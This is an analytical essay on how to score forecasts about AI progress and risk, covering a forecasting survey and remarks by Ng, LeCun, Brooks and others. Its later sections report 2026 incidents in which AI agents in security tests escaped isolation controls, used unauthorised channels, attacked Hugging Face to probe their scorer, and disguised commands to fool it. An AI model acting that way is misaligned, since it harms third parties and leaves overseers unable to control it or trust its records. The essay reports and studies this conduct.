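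Some of the errors had little to do with AI's abilities. Many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. The organisers also told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that an American government institute had measured 45%. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated revenue mainly because sales grew about 4.8-fold in a year, when many had assumed they would double or triple.

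The survey also asked indirectly about danger. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone do serious harm, and respondents estimated the chance that these ratings would rise by the end of 2025. They correctly thought the ratings for hacking and for acting independently were more likely than not to rise. But they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would rate a model "high" for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the organisers counted this as having happened.

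That verdict took some judgement, because OpenAI had changed its categories during the year. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question to be impossible to settle. If the verdict is right, a group of mostly worried forecasters underestimated a warning sign of the sort they worry about. They also greatly overestimated how worried the public would become. They had predicted test results well, but did not do as well on these two questions, which are more closely related to danger and society's reaction to it.

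### Cotra, Wildeford and the missing mainstream

Cotra and Wildeford, two of the forecasters whom Matthews cites as evidence of foresight, came 3rd and 14th in the survey. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that three of the project's staff did well among the 413 ranked entrants, with Jonas Vollmer 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo ranked 8th among the 138 entrants who answered before o3 came out.

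These are impressive personal results, but they don't show that worried people forecast better than unworried people, because most entrants were worried. Three-quarters of them put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, so worried people would take about three-quarters of the top places even if worry made no difference to accuracy. Cotra beat hundreds of others, but few of them held the views of Ng or LeCun, or even of the median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys, so her high place can't show that the entrants as a group forecast better than people who stayed away.

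The AI Futures Project also names only the staff who agreed to be identified on the leaderboard, and anyone with a poor result had a reason to decline. Lifland, who works there, decided how to settle the questions and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own entry anonymous. Most of the questions were simple enough that his role probably made little difference to the ranking.

Epoch AI split the survey's respondents into those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later, then compared the two groups' scores on the five tests, where higher is better.

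| | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2030 | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| Human-level AI after 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so these differences are tiny. The people with later dates did slightly better, but the result was not statistically significant. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

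This comparison is some evidence that expecting human-level AI very soon doesn't make someone better at forecasting next year's test scores. But the group that answered "after 2030" was not very sceptical. Nine in ten of all respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, so most of that group expected it in the 2030s. The median researcher whom AI Impacts surveyed at about the same time gave a later date than that. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about people who share Brooks's dates.

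Comparing accuracy by level of worry would be more useful for judging the track-record argument. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues published plots that divided the forecasts on each question by how dangerous respondents thought human-level AI would be. They planned to find out whether people who saw high or low risk had forecast best. The plots came out before the results, so they show what each risk group expected but not how accurate it was. Epoch AI's later analysis compares scores by expected date instead. Scores by risk group would help, but even the less worried respondents followed AI Digest or its friends closely enough to take the time to forecast test scores. They would not represent the famous dismissers of AI risk, or researchers who had never heard of the survey.

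### Good test scores and late arrival

In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher forecasts for tests such as FrontierMath. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect human-level AI to arrive late and still expect test scores to rise quickly.

A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive depends on estimates of how fast AI will improve on existing tests and how much will remain to be done once it has mastered them. Two people might both expect AI to fix 90% of the software faults in a test by next December, while one thinks human-level AI would then be three years away and the other thinks thirty. If AI does reach 90% by then, both will have predicted the test result correctly, and it won't show whose date for human-level AI is more accurate.

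Epoch AI's example is a disagreement between Lifland, whose median date was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks as a guide to progress towards human-level AI. Erdil's late date is not a forecast about benchmark scores, so a steep rise in those scores would not show that he was wrong. LeCun's comparison with high-altitude planes likewise kept rising scores from counting against him.

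RE-Bench is meant to measure how well AI can do AI research, but there is good reason to doubt that it does. Its tasks give the system quick feedback and few things to do at once, whereas a real research group may work with millions of lines of code and many projects at the same time. An AI could beat the experts on RE-Bench, as happened in 2025, and still be unable to run a laboratory.

Someone who thinks test scores mean little should forecast something they think means more, such as how much useful work AI does for paying customers, so that their view can still be checked. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become more impressive at the pace predicted by people who expect advanced AI soon, but more useful only at the pace predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him. The one large exception is revenue, a rough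 measure of usefulness, which grew almost twice as much as even this very optimistic group had forecast.

The AI Futures Project notes that its respondents were about right on test scores and gave a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, and says this would "naively" suggest that it is on course for 2030. The caveat is warranted because people who expected human-level AI later were just as accurate about the same scores, so the scores give no reason to prefer either group's date. The 2026 edition of the survey, which closed in January, asks about revenue and public opinion again, and its questions run to the end of the year.

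## How the cases compare, and what miscounting does to the score

Entrants in the forecasting contests answered precise questions with deadlines. Ng, LeCun and the others mostly made their remarks in interviews, talks and posts, so a scorer has to work out what each remark predicted, if it predicted anything. Four questions help:

1. What ability does the remark concern?
2. By when does the speaker expect it, or until when does the speaker rule it out?
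3. How confident is the speaker?
4. Would the speaker still deny the danger if that ability arrived much sooner?

A remark must answer the first two questions before anyone can score it as a forecast of AI progress. A miss should count more when the speaker was confident, because it is worse to be wrong after saying "never" than after saying "I don't know". The answer to the last question shows whether a failed forecast also weakens the speaker's case that AI is safe.

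Some remarks fail the first question. Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’* reports Ng's 2023 view that AI does not threaten humanity with extinction. That view doesn't specify an ability or a date, so no benchmark score can count against it.

Other remarks need to be split into separate claims. iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), a Korean news report, covers a press event in Seoul on 12 October at which LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, which is a description of the present and not a forecast. He also said that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule people. This is a confident forecast with no end date, and a sudden jump at any time would refute it. His denial of danger depends partly on this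 forecast, because a sudden jump would leave engineers little time to improve the guardrails.

A scorer can also mistake a claim about method for a prediction of delay because it contains the word "until". In June 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls Elon Musk’s xAI a ‘failure’*, LeCun said he didn't think there would be "generalized reliable agentic systems until they're based on world models". He would be right even if somebody built such a system from world models next year.

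The table applies the four questions to one important forecast from each person.

| Person | Ability and date | Confidence | Does the denial of danger depend on the date? | How to count the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Human-level AI, perhaps in hundreds or thousands of years (2019) | Low. He gave an enormous range. | It did in 2015, when he thought the problem too distant to work on. By 2023 it did not. | Slow and open. It looks much too late. |
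| LeCun | Human-level AI, in several years if not a decade (2024) | Moderate. He said it could take much longer. | Mostly no. He argues that intelligence brings no wish to dominate. | Open, and not especially slow. His failed forecast about the pushed table needs its own entry. |
| Brooks | Malevolent AI, not for a few hundred years (2014) | High, though he also wrote that "no one knows". | Yes, almost entirely. | Slow and open. AI already seems to have some abilities he thought very distant. |
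| Etzioni | Superintelligence, not for at least 25 years (2016) | Moderate. He relied on a poll of other researchers. | Yes. He treated a late date as a reason not to worry. | Slow, and open until 2041. |
| Zuckerberg | Computers better than people at seeing, hearing and language, by 2026 (2016) | Low. He said only that it was possible. | No. He defended AI by its benefits, such as safer cars. | Fast and partly right. People still do better at some kinds of perception. |
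| Schmidhuber | AI smarter than people, within a few decades (2017) | High. Anything else would greatly surprise him. | No. He thinks such machines will have little reason to harm people. | Fast, and open into the 2040s. |
| Marcus | Deep learning hits a wall, no date (2022) | High. He put it in his title. | He doesn't deny the danger. | Failed, if he meant that progress was about to stall. |

Everyone in the table except Marcus has dismissed the danger at some point, so a careless scorer who treated dismissal as a failed forecast of slow progress would record six failures. Only Ng, Brooks and Etzioni gave a late date, and none of their dates has passed. Zuckerberg's deadline has passed, but he expected too much progress. The same scorer would credit Marcus with foresight because he warned about AI, although recent progress counts against his forecast more than any other in the table.

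### An invented count

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone collects one quotation each from 20 people who dismissed AI risk and 10 risk thinkers, then checks the quotations against events.

| | Dismissers | Risk thinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Made a forecast that failed | 6 | 2 |
| Made a forecast that held | 2 | 4 |
| Made no forecast | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 10 |

The dismissers' eight forecasts all predicted slow progress. The other 12 dismissers only denied the danger, and four of the risk thinkers only warned of it. If the scorer counts every denial as a miss and every warning as a hit, the error rates are

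dismissers: (6 + 12) ÷ 20 = 90%

risk thinkers: 2 ÷ 10 = 20%.

If the scorer counts only forecasts, they are

dismissers: 6 ÷ 8 = 75%

risk thinkers: 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 33%.

Correcting both scores narrows the gap from 70 percentage points to 42, so miscounting produced two-fifths of the original gap. The two mistakes matter about equally, since correcting only the dismissers' score would leave a gap of 55 points and correcting only the risk thinkers' score would leave 57.

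Miscounting also makes the result look much more certain, because it counts 30 forecasts instead of 14. If the hits and misses were shuffled at random among all 30 people, the dismissers would do as badly as they did in that count only about once in 3,400 shuffles. With only the 14 people who made forecasts, they would do as badly as they actually did about 16% of the time. The smaller gap among those 14 still favours the risk thinkers, but it could easily be luck.

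Leaving out people who made no forecast also has a drawback. It rewards vagueness, because someone who never gives a date can't get one wrong. A fair scorer would therefore publish the number of people left out beside the error rates, so that readers can see that 12 of the 20 dismissers made no forecast.

Most of the dismissers in the example made no forecast, which is quite realistic. Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* quotes seven named critics and one report. The report says that a race of superhuman robots is not "on the horizon or probably even possible", and Ng makes his comparison with Mars. The other six quotations contain no forecast of how fast AI will progress. For example, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, and Etzioni likens fear of AI to weavers throwing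 their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell chose arguments he wanted to answer, so this is not a fair sample of what critics believe. But anyone who scored all eight quotations as failed forecasts would be wrong about at least six.

### Quotations that look wrong

Even a scorer who counts only forecasts can get a misleading result if the quotations are a biased selection. The 42-point gap in the example could come entirely from selection. Suppose the dismissers made 40 forecasts, half of which failed. Failed forecasts of slow progress are more entertaining, so the collector quotes 30% of them and only 10% of the successful ones. That gives six failures and two successes, as in the table. Suppose the risk thinkers made 12 forecasts, half of which also failed, and the collector quotes two of the failures and four of the successes. Both groups were wrong half the time, but their error rates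 in the quoted forecasts are 75% and 33%.

People do choose quotations this way. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* revisits Ng's remark about killer robots because it looked foolish after ChatGPT. Few people quote Brooks's prediction that driverless taxis would spread slowly, although it has held up well, because it is dull to read that something still hasn't happened.

The successes that people remember can be just as unrepresentative. Matthews writes that he does not remember everyone he met at the 2015 conference, but he recalls three people who later became prominent: Chris Olah, who helped found Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of Anthropic's Claude models; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. Matthews says they made a heavy personal bet on AI that paid off, although Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to AI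 safety full-time in 2015. An attendee who bet on an idea that failed would be much easier to forget. Matthews does mention the Extropians' failures, but his essay still doesn't show how often people in this community were right.

The remedy is to choose the people and the period first, collect all their predictions from that period, and only then check the outcomes. Brooks did something similar for his own predictions when he published his list in 2018. For the others, a scorer would have to search years of interviews, and would probably find many unremarkable forecasts that nobody has quoted.

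### The case for counting the dismissals

There is still a good argument for holding the dismissals against the people who made them. Anyone who says it is too early to work on a problem must have some idea of when the problem will arrive. If a person says this in year *t*, expects the problem in year *A* and thinks solving it will take *P* years, the claim makes sense only if

*A* > *t* + *P*.

In 2015, Ng implied a date before which the problem would not arrive, though the date depends on how long he thought the work would take. It would be 2025 if he thought ten years would be enough, or 2065 if he thought it would take fifty. Brooks and Etzioni gave their dates openly.

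Priority claims also have consequences. The field was tiny in 2015, and students choosing a research topic may have listened when Baidu's chief scientist said this one was not productive. If the danger turns out to be real and the work started too late, his claim may have contributed to the delay, even though he never committed to a year.

The formula also shows why it is wrong to count such a claim as a failed forecast. A scorer who doesn't know *P* can't work out *A*, and the speaker may have been right about *A* and wrong about *P*. Russell attacks Ng on *P*. He writes that if astronomers saw an asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody can say in advance how long a solution would take. He also rejects Ng's comparison with Mars, since nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are spending heavily to make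 AI more capable. He instead compares AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe. These objections to Ng's advice are strong, and would be just as strong if human-level AI were fifty years away.

So a priority claim deserves a separate score, based on whether early work turned out to be possible and useful. Ng scores badly on whether it was possible. He said he did not know how to work on the problem productively, but others soon found ways. Matthews credits Olah with more or less founding mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic used such methods in 2026 to study why its models had attacked real companies. The methods provided only weak evidence, so it is too early to say how useful the work will be.

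The claim that dismissers gave late dates holds for Ng, Brooks and Etzioni, three of the six in the table. A scorer can fairly enter their forecasts as provisional and note that Ng's and Brooks's look much too late. LeCun, Zuckerberg and Schmidhuber did not base their calm on a distant date, and treating them as if they had would reverse what Zuckerberg and Schmidhuber predicted.

People can also notice that AI is speeding up without becoming more afraid of it. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records their 2023 conversation about the proposed pause in training. The speaker who introduced the subject said AI had perhaps "gotten even faster" in the last year or two, and shortly afterwards called worries about human-level AI and evil robots speculative. Scoring those remarks as a forecast of slow progress would be odd.

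### Scoring the denial of danger

People who dismissed AI risk can still be wrong about the danger even if they never predicted slow progress. Testing their denials takes evidence other than the pace of progress, such as whether AI systems do harmful things that nobody asked for, whether safeguards prevent this, and how much damage results.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, though METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out alongside METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Someone who saw only that finding might have guessed that METR considered the July models very dangerous.

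The best evidence about danger so far comes from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers during security tests. The companies had told the agents to break into test targets, and had switched off or left out some of the safeguards used in the public versions. OpenAI, which calls its incident a "warning shot", reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, shared information through unauthorised channels, and took dangerous actions that no human directed.

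The agents were apparently trying to pass a test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used the main unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check their methods. They therefore attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI says its scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

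This is strong evidence in the dispute between LeCun and Russell over whether a machine needs destructive drives to do harm. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". LeCun was right that a machine need not have an urge to dominate, but the agents did harm without one, as Russell had warned.

LeCun interprets the incidents differently. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that he blames the incidents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated computers in which companies test AI. El Destape's *Está delirando* adds that he thinks the agents did what their makers designed them to do.

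The companies' own findings partly support him. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline, as it intended. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure on the same test more than 100-fold. It also says its monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody had applied the system to these tests.

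However, a leaky sandbox cannot explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task, so it is hard to say they were doing what their makers had designed them to do.

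LeCun's explanation also creates a problem for his own case, because if safety depends on engineers getting the guardrails right, as he says, then their failures are evidence of danger. Two of the leading companies failed to keep dangerous tests away from other people's computers, and an internal team at OpenAI had seen warning signs in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. LeCun can reply that engineers learn from such failures, as they did with jet engines.

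Anthropic has some evidence for that reply. In its simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models took that action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the lower rate to draw conclusions about the real world.

Anthropic also corrected its first explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet they could reach as a simulation. It later re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident and changed the evidence it was given. Making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says its models showed recklessness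 and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anyone scoring claims about danger should therefore be careful about accepting an AI's own account of why it acted as it did.

None of this shows that AI will or could cause human extinction. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task, coordinated with one another or tried to evade oversight. When it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it found no other case as severe as the four it already knew about. At OpenAI some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". These findings weaken the claim that current AI systems are generally hostile, but they don't show what more capable systems would do.

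The Hugging Face attack is more worrying than Anthropic's incidents on two of those points, because the agents coordinated and tried to falsify records. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which agents both exceeded their task and deceived people, but none in which they effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent had disguised one command as another in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated in July. These were small-scale tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but people investigating the attack had to rely on the same records.

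Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact non-public information. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also say that wanting companies to stay willing to invite outside investigators affected some of their judgement calls about the report, though they stand by their conclusions.

Cotra, one of the three investigators, is far more alarmed than LeCun. In a personal post, she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The four questions apply to warnings as well as denials, and her statement fails them because nobody can measure how close an incident is to takeover. But she also made a forecast that is much easier to check. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to set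 up a rogue deployment, a group of AI agents running inside an AI company without permission, and keep it hidden and running.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides a baseline. METR judged that the agents AI companies were using internally could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. If agents still can't make them very hard to shut down next March, that will count against Cotra's forecast. If they can, LeCun will find it harder to argue that guardrails are keeping up, though that would still not show that extinction is likely. METR tentatively plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026.
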